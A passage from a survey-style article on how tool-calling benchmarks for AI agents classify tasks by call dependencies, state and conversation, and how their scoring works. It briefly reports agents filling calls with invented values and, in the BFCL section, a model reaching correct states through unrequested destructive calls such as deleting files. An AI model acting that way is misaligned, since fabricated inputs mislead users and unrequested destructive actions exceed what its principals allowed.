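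These results suggest, though Liu and colleagues do not say so, that in some of these tasks the second call did not need the first call's output. The scores give a rough lower limit on how many. Across 80 runs, four for each of the 20 tasks, Claude made the right calls in 69 and arranged them as the reference required in 41. That leaves 28 runs with the right calls in the wrong arrangement, which must come from at least seven tasks because each task had only four runs.

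The inference rests partly on what Liu and colleagues say about Claude's habits and partly on the scoring rules. An agent that makes exactly two correct calls but misses the reference order has either sent them together or made the second one first. Either way, it wrote the second call without the result of the first. The only other possibility under these rules is that the agent repeated a call and the scoring program counted the copies as one.

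Other models show the same pattern. Across all models, the average score on serial tasks fell by roughly 11 points from TFS to TEFS in the daily domain and 12 in the professional domain, although the averages cover slightly different sets of models. Qwen3-235B-Thinking may be a more extreme case of parallel calling than Claude, which Liu and colleagues present as the extreme case. Under TEFS it scored 80.00 on daily parallel tasks and only 8.75 on daily serial tasks, while the version without extended reasoning scored 73.75 and 66.25. A model that nearly always sends its calls together would produce such a gap between parallel and serial scores.

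The scoring program may also not have compared every argument, which would let a call match without the result it supposedly needed. Suppose a task asks the agent to look up the weather and email it to a colleague. Different agents would word the email differently, so the program might check only the recipient's address. An agent that sent both calls at once, with an invented forecast in the email, would then pass under TFS, even though the email depended on the result of the weather lookup.

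The agent may also have known the intermediate value already. For example, an agent that has to convert five miles to kilometres and then record the distance can do the conversion without the converter. Patel and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write scripts for 52 chains of 2 to 20 calls, supplying every intermediate value itself, and it got 88.5% of them right. With ordinary calls, where it could read each result before going on, it got 90.4%. This shortcut works for arithmetic and general knowledge, but not for values the agent has to look up, such as a hotel's ID.

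Finally, some tasks may contain only an ordering dependency. For example, if a user asks an agent to create a folder and save a file in it, and gives the names of both, the agent can write the two calls at once. This is a mistake only if the application might run them out of order.

How to interpret TEFS depends on which explanation is right. If the calls were independent, Claude's arrangement was faster and lost points for its efficiency. If the email contained an invented forecast, the penalty was deserved, and credit should not have been given under TFS. In the converter case, the agent took a risk that happened to pay off.

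Because the tools are simulated, a designer could tell some of these cases apart by changing the value that the first tool returns, such as a hotel ID, and checking whether the correct second call changes too. If the second call stays the same, no data passes between the calls, and the task is serial only if their order matters. If it changes, an agent that sends both calls together can no longer match the reference by knowing the usual answer, so any such run that still passes suggests that the scoring program ignores an argument.

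## Describing a task by its dependency graph

Two calls can form only two dependency graphs, so the labels "serial" and "parallel" fully describe MCPAgentBench's two-call tasks. Three calls can form six graphs and four calls can form 31, and MCPAgentBench labels all of these "multi-tool". "Serial" is also vague for longer tasks, where it could mean a chain in which each call needs the one before, a hotel search whose result three later calls use, or three price lookups whose results go into one comparison.

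Some researchers therefore describe a task by its whole dependency graph. Xu and colleagues see a similar change in agent design. Early agents typically made one call after another, which worked well for simple lookups but poorly for nested or independent calls. Many later agents plan with an explicit graph.

### From HuggingGPT to TaskBench

*HuggingGPT* (2023) introduced a system in which ChatGPT splits a request into parts and gives each part to an AI model from Hugging Face, an online library of models. For each part, ChatGPT writes a name, an ID, the IDs of any parts it depends on, and the arguments. If an argument is the output of an earlier part, ChatGPT writes a placeholder with that part's ID, and the program later replaces the placeholder with the output. Parts with no unfinished dependencies run at the same time.

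The evaluation had three types of request. "Show me a funny image of a cat" is a single task. Replacing the cat in a picture with a dog is a sequential task, because it takes several operations in a row. Deciding which of two images is more like a third is a graph task, because the final comparison uses the results of separate branches of work.

The researchers also scored each type of task differently. For single tasks, the planned operation had to match the reference. For sequential tasks, they counted the changes needed to turn the plan into the reference. For graph tasks, they asked GPT-4 to judge the plan, since a request can have several valid plans. On 46 complex requests that experts had labelled, GPT-4 planned 41% of the sequential tasks and 58% of the graph tasks correctly. This suggests that graph tasks are no harder than sequential ones, but 46 requests are too few to be sure.

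*TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) kept the three types but renamed them node, chain and directed acyclic graph (DAG). A DAG is any set of arrows without loops, so a chain is also a DAG, but *TaskBench* uses the term for branching graphs, in which a tool depends on several earlier tools or feeds several later ones.

Most benchmark designers start with a request and work out which calls it needs. Shen and colleagues did the reverse, in four stages:

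1. Build a tool graph. Each node is a tool, and an edge, or arrow, joins two tools if one could follow the other in some task. There are three such graphs: 23 Hugging Face tools with 225 edges, 40 multimedia tools with 449, and 40 daily-life services with 1,560. In the first two, an edge means that the first tool's output has the type, such as text or image, that the second tool takes as input.
2. Sample a piece of the graph. A program draws a node, a chain or a DAG, with up to ten tools.
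3. Write the request backwards. GPT-4 receives the sampled piece and writes a request that should need exactly those tools in that arrangement. It also fills in the arguments.
4. Filter the results. GPT-4 criticizes its own work, a program checks that the nodes and edges still match the sample, and human experts revise or remove what is left. About 62% of the samples survived.

With this method, the designers know a task's structure before the request exists and can produce thousands of tasks of any shape. But GPT-4 generated the reference solutions and was also one of the models tested. It came first in tool selection in all three domains, and some of its lead may come from being scored against its own solutions.

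TaskBench also leaves out some simple tasks. The instructions to GPT-4 allow each tool only once per task, so a request for the weather in Paris and London could not appear. Purely parallel tasks also seem to be missing. None of the three types covers several calls with no edges between them, and the average Hugging Face sample has 3.47 tools and 2.46 edges. That is about one fewer edge than tools, as one would expect if all the tools in a sample were linked in a single graph.

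### Node F1 and edge F1

In TaskBench, the model reads the request and the tool descriptions and writes a complete plan, with placeholders for results it has not seen. No tool runs during the test. Shen and colleagues wrote documentation for the daily-life services but did not build them.

Two scores compare the plan's graph with the reference. Both use F1, which penalizes missing items as well as unnecessary ones:

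F1 = 2 × correct items / (items in the plan + items in the reference)

Node F1 counts tools. Edge F1 counts edges, and an edge is correct only if both its ends match the reference.

Shen and colleagues give an example in which a user wants an audio file downloaded, cleaned of background noise, given a reverb effect and joined to a second recording. The reference plan is a chain of four tools: downloader, noise reduction, effects, splicer. GPT-3.5-turbo and CodeLlama-13b both left out the downloader. CodeLlama-13b also sent the output of the noise reduction directly to the splicer in place of the second recording. The scores below take the edges from the arguments in each plan.

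| | Tools correct / planned / in reference | Node F1 | Edges correct / planned / in reference | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3 / 3 / 4 | 0.86 | 2 / 2 / 3 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama-13b | 3 / 3 / 4 | 0.86 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 0.67 |

The plans have the same node F1, and only edge F1 reflects CodeLlama's extra mistake. A plan with the right hotel search and booking that put the booking first would have a node F1 of 1 and an edge F1 of 0.

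The models in the next table are now outdated, but all of them scored lower on edges than on nodes. The scores are out of 100.

| | Hugging Face: node / edge | Multimedia: node / edge | Daily life: node / edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.5 / 54.7 | 90.9 / 69.3 | 96.9 / 80.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 69.5 / 33.4 | 72.8 / 44.0 | 85.4 / 60.7 |
| CodeLlama-13b | 53.2 / 14.6 | 62.8 / 24.6 | 87.7 / 63.2 |

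Part of the gap arises because an edge counts as correct only if both its tools are correct. As a rough check, suppose GPT-4 chose each tool correctly with a probability equal to its node F1. It would then have both tools right for about 66% of the Hugging Face edges, 83% of the multimedia edges and 94% of the daily-life edges. Its edge scores are 12 to 13 points lower than that in each domain, so it also made mistakes connecting tools it had chosen correctly.

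### Why single-tool tasks could score lower than chains

GPT-3.5-turbo had a node F1 of 56.91 on single-tool Hugging Face tasks and 72.63 on chains. With the daily-life services, the scores were 52.18 and 90.80. Claude 2 also scored lower on single-tool tasks in all three domains. It seems unlikely that choosing several tools is really easier for these models than choosing one.

A likely explanation is that the models planned too much. If a model adds one unnecessary tool, its node F1 falls to 0.67 on a single-tool task but only to 0.89 on a task with four tools. Shen and colleagues do not say how often this happened, but they asked every model for a list of steps, tools and links, which may have encouraged models to plan several steps where one was enough.

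Partial credit also makes long tasks look easier than they are. On multimedia tasks, GPT-4's node F1 was 97 for single tools and 90 for chains. Shen and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4 got the entire graph right, evidently on the same tasks. That rate fell from 96% with one tool to 54% with four and 25% with eight. Node F1 is therefore a poor measure of how difficulty varies with task shape, though it is a fair way to compare two models on tasks of the same shape.

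### What an edge means

The daily-life graph has 40 tools and 1,560 edges. Since 40 × 39 = 1,560, every tool has an edge to every other tool, in both directions. Shen and colleagues did this deliberately and call the edges "temporal", meaning that they record only order. But a graph with every possible edge carries no information about the tools. The order of a sampled chain is arbitrary until GPT-4 writes a request that asks for the tasks in that order. If only data dependencies count, a daily-life "chain" may have no edges and consist of parallel calls.

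GPT-4's edge scores fit this reading. Its edge F1 on chains was within three points of its edge F1 on DAGs in the other two domains, but in the daily-life services domain it was 83.47 on chains and 42.01 on DAGs. A request can convey a simple order by listing the tasks in sequence, and a model can copy that order into its plan. When no data passes between the tasks, conveying that the third must wait for the first but not the second is much harder. GPT-4's overall edge score for the domain, 80.53, is so close to its chain score that few branching tasks can have remained in the test set.

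The Hugging Face and multimedia edges represent possible data flow, but they show only that the types match. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) object in *In-N-Out* that linking tools by type often connects tools that do not belong together. For example, in one of the faulty samples that Shen and colleagues found, the user wants articles on climate change, an analysis of their sentiment, and a translation of any that are not in English. The reference solution sends the sentiment result to the translator. The graph allows this edge because both tools handle text, but the user wanted the articles translated.

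Lee and colleagues instead had two experienced developers judge whether each output of one function could sensibly serve as a particular input of another. Among 93 web services, a service could take input from 12 others on average, or 13% of those available. Among 457 functions from simulated everyday apps, the average was 32, or 7%. In comparison, TaskBench's Hugging Face graph connects 44% of the possible pairs and its multimedia graph 29%. Some of this difference may arise because media tools are easy to combine, but it also suggests that matching types is too loose a test.

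A graph can also record the type of each edge. Yue and colleagues mark an edge as hard if the later tool needs a value or state from the earlier one, and as soft if the order is optional. Their graph of 50,011 tools has 43,087 hard edges and 104,416 soft ones. Language models labelled the edges, so these counts are estimates. Still, if about 70% of the plausible links between tools are optional, a benchmark that treats all edges alike will classify as serial many tasks that an agent could do in parallel.

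### How good the requests are

Shen and colleagues asked three experts to rate 50 samples from 1 to 5. For comparison, the experts also rated requests that GPT-4 wrote from the sampled tools without their edges, and requests for which GPT-4 chose the tools itself.

| How GPT-4 wrote the request | Naturalness | Complexity | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tools and edges | 3.89 | 4.01 | 3.66 |
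| From tools only | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.62 |
| With its own choice of tools | 2.18 | 2.01 | 3.64 |

The edges made the requests more natural and more complex. Some of the increase in complexity is expected, because the complexity criteria explicitly include the number of tools and the relations between them. The edges hardly changed alignment, the most important property for grading, which measures whether the reference solution does what the user asked.

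In a separate check of 148 samples, the researchers found errors in 18 (12%). Some requests lacked necessary details, and some solutions had wrong arguments or dependencies. Other requests were impractical, such as one to analyze the sentiment of a sentence about a training video, expand the sentence, find the video's address and change the video's speed. GPT-4 apparently had to invent a request for a set of tools that people would be unlikely to combine.

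### NESTFUL's nested calls

*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) has 1,861 tasks with executable tools, so a program can check the final answer as well as the plan. Of these tasks, 1,415 are mathematical word problems that need an average of 5.1 calls, and 446 use general Python functions and need an average of 2.1. Every task is supposed to contain a nested call, meaning one that depends on data from an earlier call.

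In the main test, the model writes all the calls in one response and labels each one, so that later calls can use the label to refer to its result. In one problem, the model has to find the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet.

| Label | Function | Arguments | Result when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| var_0 | square_area | 3.4 | 11.56 |
| var_1 | divide | `$var_0.result$`, 2 | 5.78 |
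| var_2 | divide | `$var_1.result$`, pi | 1.84 |
| var_3 | sqrt | `$var_2.result$` | 1.36 |

The program fills in the references as it runs the calls, so this task takes only one step despite its depth of four. The labels also distinguish the two calls to the division function, which a TaskBench plan could not do because each tool appears in it only once.

Full-sequence match requires the same functions and arguments as the reference solution, while win rate requires only that the calls run and lead to the right answer. For example, a model could solve the poster problem by multiplying pi by 2, dividing the poster's area by the result and taking the square root. The radius would be correct, so the solution would count as a win but not a match. GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, matched the reference on 28% of tasks and won on 60%, so more than half of its wins came from solutions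 that differed from the reference.

Win rate is the better measure of whether a model can solve the problem, but a win does not prove that the model used the tools. Basu and colleagues also tested agents that made one call at a time and read each result, and the best of these sometimes did a tool's work themselves. A full-sequence match should win, because the reference calls run and give the right answer, but the model xLAM-8x22b matched 17% of the references and won on only 6% of tasks. One possible reason is that the comparison ignores labels, so a solution with a missing label can match the reference but fail when run.

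*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) gives more recent results. It also introduces HEART, a system of four small models that plan the calls, run them, check the results and plan again if something went wrong. Each system in the table received three solved examples first.

| | Full-sequence match | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 28% | 60% |
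| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 68% |
| HEART | 47% | 79% |

HEART leads because it can plan again. With one solved example, it had a win rate of 75%, which fell to 33% when it could not plan again. The single models had to write all their calls before seeing any result.

The gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is eight points, which is surprisingly small given how much models have improved at mathematics. The notation may lower some models' scores. Basu and colleagues believed that none of the open models they tested had been trained on it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that its models rarely passed results between calls on NESTFUL, because their training had covered references to identifiers and addresses but not to computed values. A low score may therefore mean that a model cannot write the references, even if it can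 work out which calls depend on which.

Small models can often name the right functions without solving the task. Popescu and colleagues measured function F1, a metric similar to node F1, and the share of tasks each model solved. Qwen3-8B had a function F1 of 0.98 but solved only 34.5% of tasks, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.93 but solved 6%. As in TaskBench, choosing the tools was easier than connecting them and filling in their arguments.

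Because NESTFUL records dependencies, Basu and colleagues could also compare results across dependency graphs of different shapes. The four best models had win rates of around 75% on tasks with a single dependency, and the rates dropped sharply with two or more. The models also did much worse when a call needed the results of two others than when it needed the result of only one. But the Python tasks average 2.1 calls, so most of them must have a single dependency, while the longer tasks are mostly mathematical word problems. Some of the drop may therefore come from the mathematics.

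### Precise graphs and simple labels

A graph's main advantage is that it can allow several correct solutions. If an agent makes the four calls of the mixed trip to Paris and London one at a time, there are 24 possible orders, and the 12 that put the hotel search before the booking are correct. A single reference sequence would reject 11 of those 12. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), human experts label the dependencies, a program lists every order that satisfies them, and the scorer checks each call against the list as the agent works. The scorer can also check whether the agent took the most efficient route. With this method, the HuggingGPT researchers would not have needed GPT-4 to judge which orders were valid.

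The method depends on having the right edges, and people often disagree about those, whereas the number of calls is much less open to dispute. Two developers working for Lee and colleagues had practised together on 100 pairs, but they still initially disagreed on 28% of the web-service pairs they judged and 19% of the everyday-app pairs.

Graphs are also too varied to serve as categories. Four calls alone can form 31 different graphs, so most benchmarks would have only a few tasks for each. *DisasterBench* (2026) sorts its 233 tasks into only three types: node, chain and branching. When it sorts them by depth, it puts the deepest tasks into one group because there are so few. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares planning methods by node and edge F1, which measure how well a plan matches the reference but don't identify its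 shape.

Depth and breadth, the two numbers that Otani and colleagues use, distinguish a chain of four calls from four independent ones, but they do not capture every difference in structure. For example, a chain of three calls plus one unrelated call has the same depth and breadth as the question about Google and Instagram, although only the question requires the agent to combine the results of two branches. If a benchmark stores the graph instead of only a label such as "serial", it can report depth, breadth or the label, and readers who need more detail can examine the edges.

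## Classifying tasks by state, conversation and ambiguity

Two tasks can have the same dependency graph and still be very different to carry out. Finding and booking a hotel takes two calls whether the traveller gives the dates at once, forgets to mention them, or changes them halfway through. On one view, call structure is therefore secondary, and tasks differ mainly in what the agent has to keep track of, infer and ask.

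### A message that the phone cannot send

"State" here means the stored facts that tools read or change, such as a phone's settings or an airline's bookings. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to text someone. The agent finds the person's number and calls the messaging tool, which returns a connection error because the phone's mobile service is off. The agent has to turn the service on and try again.

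No value passes from the settings tool to the messaging tool, so this is an ordering dependency, like logging in before deleting a message. But the user doesn't know about it, and the agent may learn of it only from the error. The calls needed also depend on the phone's initial settings. In the last row below, low battery mode stops the agent from switching on the service.

| Phone at the start | Required calls | Depth |
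|---|---|---|
| Service on | Find contact, send message | 2 |
| Service off | Find contact, switch on service, send message | 2 |
| Service off, low battery mode on | Find contact, switch off low battery mode, switch on service, send message | 3 |

The request and the tools are the same in all three rows, so the request alone doesn't determine the graph. A benchmark could store the right graph for each row, but "three calls, depth two" wouldn't show that the agent had to discover that one of the calls was needed.

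### ToolSandbox's categories

ToolSandbox has 1,032 test scenarios and 34 tools, for jobs such as messaging, reminders and phone settings. GPT-4o plays the user. A scenario can belong to several categories at once:

- Single or multiple tool call: whether the task needs one call or several. "Multiple" here refers to the calls, unlike in BFCL's single-turn categories.
- Single or multiple user turn: whether the first message contains everything the agent needs.
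- State dependency: whether a tool works only when some setting is right, as with the text message.
- Canonicalization: whether the agent has to convert the user's words into the form a tool accepts. To turn "this Friday" into a date, for example, it must first find out today's date.
- Insufficient information: whether the designers have withheld a tool that the task needs, so that the agent should recognize that it cannot finish.

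Lu and colleagues also vary the tool list by adding distractor tools, scrambling tool names or removing argument descriptions. The user's task stays the same, so differences in performance show fairly directly how the tool list contributes to difficulty. Comparing the categories doesn't isolate a cause in this way, because they overlap and contain different tasks.

### Milestones and minefields

A fixed list of calls would be a poor reference solution for the text message, since one sensible agent might check the settings first and another might wait for the error. Lu and colleagues instead define milestones, which are events that must happen at some point in the run. The text message has four:

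1. The phone's settings show that mobile service is on.
2. The agent searches for the right contact.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after the first two milestones.
4. The phone's message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after the third.

The first two can happen in either order, so the milestones form a graph of events instead of calls. The scoring program rates how well each moment of the run matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then finds the matching with the highest average rating among those that follow the required order. A failed first attempt to send the message does not lower the score, whereas MCPAgentBench gives no credit for a run with an extra call.

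A minefield is an event that must not happen. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. Any call to the tool that calculates the difference between two times would therefore contain an invented value. GPT-4 made such a call and scored zero, because

score = milestone score, if the run triggers no minefield; otherwise 0.

Though dated, the 2024 results show why state deserved its own category. On state dependency, GPT-4 scored 69.2 while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6, and Claude 3 Opus scored 74.5 while the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet scored 84.5. Lu and colleagues found that the larger models tended to issue dependent calls together, so a message might be sent before the service was turned on. GPT-4o scored 84.0, however, so size alone did not cause the problem.

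The insufficient-information scores are harder to interpret. Mistral 7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o 42.0, although their overall averages were 29.8 and 73.0. Mistral often failed to call tools when it should have, and not calling a tool is the right behaviour when a necessary one is missing. A fair test of restraint also needs matching tasks in which the agent should call a tool.

### BFCL's multi-turn categories

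The multi-turn part of BFCL contains such matching tasks. It has 800 conversations, 200 in each of four categories, and the categories are variations on the same scenarios. The conversations use simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency.

| Category | Change from the base conversation | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Carry out each request |
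| Missing parameters | One request lacks a necessary value, which the user supplies in the next turn | Ask for the value |
| Missing functions | A necessary function is unavailable for one turn | Say what is missing |
| Long context | The model has much more material to read | Carry out each request |

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) adds that the model cannot infer a missing parameter from the state of the services, so it has to ask for it. *Critical-State RL* (2026) explains that when a function is missing, the next user message is empty, and BFCL replaces it with a fixed notice that the function is now available.

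Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, point out that each missing-parameter or missing-function conversation has the same reference calls as its base conversation, plus one extra turn for which the reference solution is empty. If a model scores lower when a value is missing, the structure of the reference solution therefore cannot be the reason.

*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes how BFCL checks the outcome. The program runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The model passes only if, after every user turn, the visible state of the two copies matches and the results the model has obtained so far include every result that the reference calls returned. Extra calls are not penalized if they leave the state as it should be, so a model could delete a file and recreate it and still pass.

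The table gives official scores in percent. The GPT-4o figures come from *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) and the others from Kovalenko and Redchych.

| Model | Base | Missing functions | Missing parameters | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 72.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 66.0 |
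| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 35.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 61.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 | 58.0 |

All five models lose 12 to 26 points when a parameter is missing. Small differences mean little, because retesting the same open model changed the outcome of 22 to 147 of the 800 conversations.

Surprisingly, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model, beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 in every category. Kovalenko and Redchych also scored the runs under a stricter rule, which fails any conversation with a repeated write or an unrequested destructive call, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Under that rule, Claude led by 59.1% to 53.6% on average. Llama-xLAM often reached the right state after taking actions nobody had asked for.

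### The question that BFCL does not score

BFCL does not check the turn on which information is missing, because the reference solution for that turn is empty. The model goes on to the next turn whether it asks which stock to buy or guesses. A guess counts against the model only if its effects cause a later check to fail. Liu and Han found that BFCL's maintainers once checked this turn but removed the check eight days later, choosing instead to assess whether the model performed correctly once it had the information.

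The user's messages also follow a fixed script, so the user never answers the model's questions. A model that asks for confirmation instead of making a call fails the conversation if the reference has a call on that turn.

Liu and Han used 223 matched pairs to measure whether a model acts only when it has the necessary information. Each pair contains the same request with and without that information, and the reference call would change something, such as placing an order. The model should attempt a change in the first case and hold back in the second. The two success rates average 50% for a model that always acts or never acts.

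| Model | Official score on the incomplete versions | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

GPT-5.4 came first of seven models on this measure and sixth on the official score. Its lead is small enough to be due to chance, but a second experiment shows the mismatch between the two scores more clearly. Liu and Han added an instruction telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions. Its official score on missing parameters rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, even though it attempted a change on 22.8% of the incomplete requests, up from 11.4%. The average of its two success rates barely changed because it also acted more often when it should have.

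Some models do better when the user can answer their questions. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote a rule-based simulated user that can say yes, say no or repeat the request. With this user, Claude Haiku 5.5's average rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, with the largest gain on missing parameters. Most of the other models gained little or nothing because they rarely asked questions or didn't reliably act on the answers.

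BFCL's later agentic tasks cover web search and memory. For these, the program checks the model's final reply for the correct answer instead of comparing states. The web-search questions need several searches, and BFCL runs them with and without the short extracts that search engines show under each result. The memory tasks use the same questions but vary the kind of store in which the model saves information.

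### Scoring by the final database

Tau-bench and its successor, tau²-bench, simulate customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon et al., 2026) explains that a task succeeds if the final state matches the one that the reference calls would produce, whatever route the agent takes. The benchmark can also check particular calls or what the agent tells the customer, but for most tasks these checks don't affect the main score.

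*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes Tau²-bench as covering airlines, retail and telecoms, with a shared state that both the agent and the customer can change. In a telecoms task, for example, the agent may ask the customer to switch airplane mode on and off. The three domains have different tools and rules, so a gap between their scores has no single cause.

Keren and colleagues tested models from 2025 and early 2026 on a corrected version of tau²-bench. The best scores were 82% for airlines, 92% for retail and 94% for telecoms, which leaves little room to distinguish newer models.

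### Structural and interaction difficulty

To make harder tasks, Keren and colleagues separate two sources of difficulty. Structural difficulty comes from the reference sequence of tools, including its length and how many calls write data instead of reading it. Interaction difficulty comes from vague instructions, a confusing initial state, and an uncooperative user.

Their method, TASTE, starts from the tools instead of a story:

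1. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of up to 15 tools, choosing each tool from the two before it. A language model judges whether each sequence could solve a realistic task, and the statistical model learns from these judgments. In tests, 86.7% of its proposals were plausible, against 6.7% for tools drawn at random.
2. A program groups similar sequences and picks a representative from each group.
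3. A language model writes a request and database records that fit each sequence. Another agent checks that the task is solvable, with the help of a shuffled and incomplete list of the reference calls.
4. A language model makes the task harder without changing the reference calls. It may have the user withhold information or make false claims, and it may add decoy records, such as a full flight on the right route.

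In the original version of one airline task, the customer gives both reservation numbers and the correct card, and asks for a fair $50 in compensation. The harder version has the same ten reference calls, but the customer tells the agent to find the reservations in his profile, insists on a card that isn't on file, falsely claims Platinum status and demands $150.

Even this change affects the dependency graph. In the original, the agent can look up the reservations immediately because the customer has given the reservation numbers. In the harder version, it has to read his profile first, which creates a data dependency between two calls that were independent. The tool sequence doesn't show this because it records only the tools' names and order. Interaction and call structure are therefore less separate than the terms suggest.

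The scores below are success rates in percent on the corrected tau²-bench and on the new tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer.

| Agent | Airline: old / new | Retail: old / new | Telecoms: old / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 / 64 | 67 / 54 | 81 / 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 / 34 | 88 / 44 | 90 / 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 / 49 | 92 / 59 | 55 / 44 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49 / 41 | 47 / 47 | 53 / 48 |

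Nearly all the scores fell, and faulty tasks are unlikely to be the main reason. Keren and colleagues checked by hand the 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and judged them all valid. But the table doesn't show which kind of difficulty lowered the scores, because the new tasks are also longer. The average airline sequence grew from 2.8 calls to 11.4.

Comparing each new task before and after the last stage gives better evidence about interaction, because the reference calls stay the same. For two agents on airline and retail tasks, success rates fell by 36% to 55% when Gemini 3 made the tasks harder, and by 16% to 37% when GPT-5.2 did. These percentages are relative to the success rates before the last stage.

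Structure had effects of a similar size. On average, success was 30% lower on the longer half of the tasks than on the shorter half, and 43% lower on the half with the larger share of write calls. These comparisons are less controlled, because long tasks differ from short ones in more than length, but they are still evidence against treating the required calls as secondary. Keren and colleagues didn't measure dependencies, so the results don't show whether serial calls are harder than parallel ones.

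### Four dimensions

Xu and colleagues include both call structure and interaction in their survey of benchmarks for long tasks. They propose four dimensions:

- Topology: how the calls depend on one another, including nesting and branching.
- Length: how many calls or rounds the task takes. Tool Decathlon averages about 20 rounds, while runs in UltraHorizon average more than 400 calls.
- Changing environments: whether tool results, interruptions or a user's corrections alter the situation as the agent works. Xu and colleagues put ToolSandbox, tau-bench and tau²-bench here.
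- Persistent state and self-correction: whether the agent has to preserve intermediate results, remember commitments, notice errors and recover from them.

Xu and colleagues describe the four dimensions as interdependent and list ToolSandbox under both of the last two, so a task can be classified on all four. The text-message task, for example, has a depth of two and needs three calls, and the agent must also react to an error and remember to send the message again.

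### The case for call-structure categories

Defenders of call-structure categories can reply that a low score on these richer tasks is hard to explain. A designer can take two calls and change only whether the second depends on the first, but the harder airline task differs from the easier one in the customer's honesty, the information he gives and the compensation he demands. Xu and colleagues themselves say that asking whether a benchmark isolates a specific failure is often more informative than asking whether agents reach the right end state.

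A simulated user adds another source of error. In ToolSandbox, GPT-4o made mistakes as the user in about 8% of conversations, even after Lu and colleagues had told it what it should know and shown it sample dialogues. The choice of model for the user can affect results even more. In Keren and colleagues' tests on the older telecoms tasks, DeepSeek 3.1 succeeded 53% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer and 80% with GPT-5.2. In retail, the same change of customer lowered GPT-5.2's success rate as the agent from 92% to 69%. A fixed script avoids this variation, but the user cannot answer questions.

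Scores for long conversations also combine failures from different turns. Liu and Han examined BFCL conversations in which a model correctly did not act on the incomplete request but still failed the conversation. In 28% of them, the model had already failed before that request, and in half it made a mistake carrying out a later request. The official score for missing parameters therefore reflects many abilities besides noticing that a parameter is missing.

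In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) note that tau-bench, tau²-bench and AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, need working databases to provide realistic state, and that these take considerable effort to build and revise. They propose having a language model simulate the state instead, which saves effort but adds the simulation as another possible cause when a task fails.

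These are good reasons to keep simple categories, but it may still be possible to isolate state and conversation. Liu and Han's pairs differ by one missing value or function, and the score comes from the turn where the difference occurs. A designer could test the text-message task in the same way, once with the service on and once with it off. Call-structure benchmarks also need to control for other differences between tasks. For example, the serial and parallel tasks in MCPAgentBench are different requests, so they may differ in more than their dependencies.

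## Whether call structure predicts difficulty and separates abilities

A controlled test of whether dependencies make tasks harder would change only the dependency graph. MCPAgentBench does not isolate the graph in this way, but FuncBenchGen, a program introduced in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, comes close by generating both the functions and the tasks.

### Tasks generated from a hidden graph

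FuncBenchGen starts with a dependency graph and turns each node into a function with a meaningless name, such as func_yep. Every variable is a random three-digit number. The agent gets the list of functions, one or more starting values (for example, mfmjsy = 731) and the name of a target variable whose value it must find. It never sees the graph, so it has to work out which outputs fit which inputs from the types given in each function's description. A function returns the right number only if the agent supplies the right inputs. Otherwise it returns a random number and no error message.

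A researcher can set three properties separately:

- The number of required functions.
- The depth of the graph. The program first lays out a chain of the chosen depth, then attaches the other required functions without making the longest chain any longer.
- The distractors. A connected distractor accepts the output of a required function but leads nowhere useful. A disconnected distractor fits none of the required functions.

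In a hotel booking task, a connected distractor would be a tool that takes the hotel's ID and returns photographs, and a disconnected one would look up song lyrics. Because the program generates new functions for every test, the tasks can't have been in a model's training data.

### The effects of depth and distractors

The researchers tested seven models from 2025, and GPT-5 was the best by a wide margin. It found the target value in 72.5% of tasks with five required functions, 38.2% with ten and 15.0% with twenty. The agents could issue several calls in one step.

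Depth made a large difference even among tasks that all needed ten function calls. The paper measures depth in arrows, but the depths given here count calls, so they are one higher. GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time at a depth of two, where nine functions feed their results into the tenth, but less than 30% of the time at depths of five to nine.

But deeper tasks were not always harder. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B did slightly better at depths of nine and ten, where the graph is close to a single chain, than at depths of six to eight. A chain offers only one useful call at a time, while in a branching graph the agent also has to decide which branches it needs and remember to return to them. Classifying tasks only as serial or parallel would hide this difference, because the hardest tasks mix the two.

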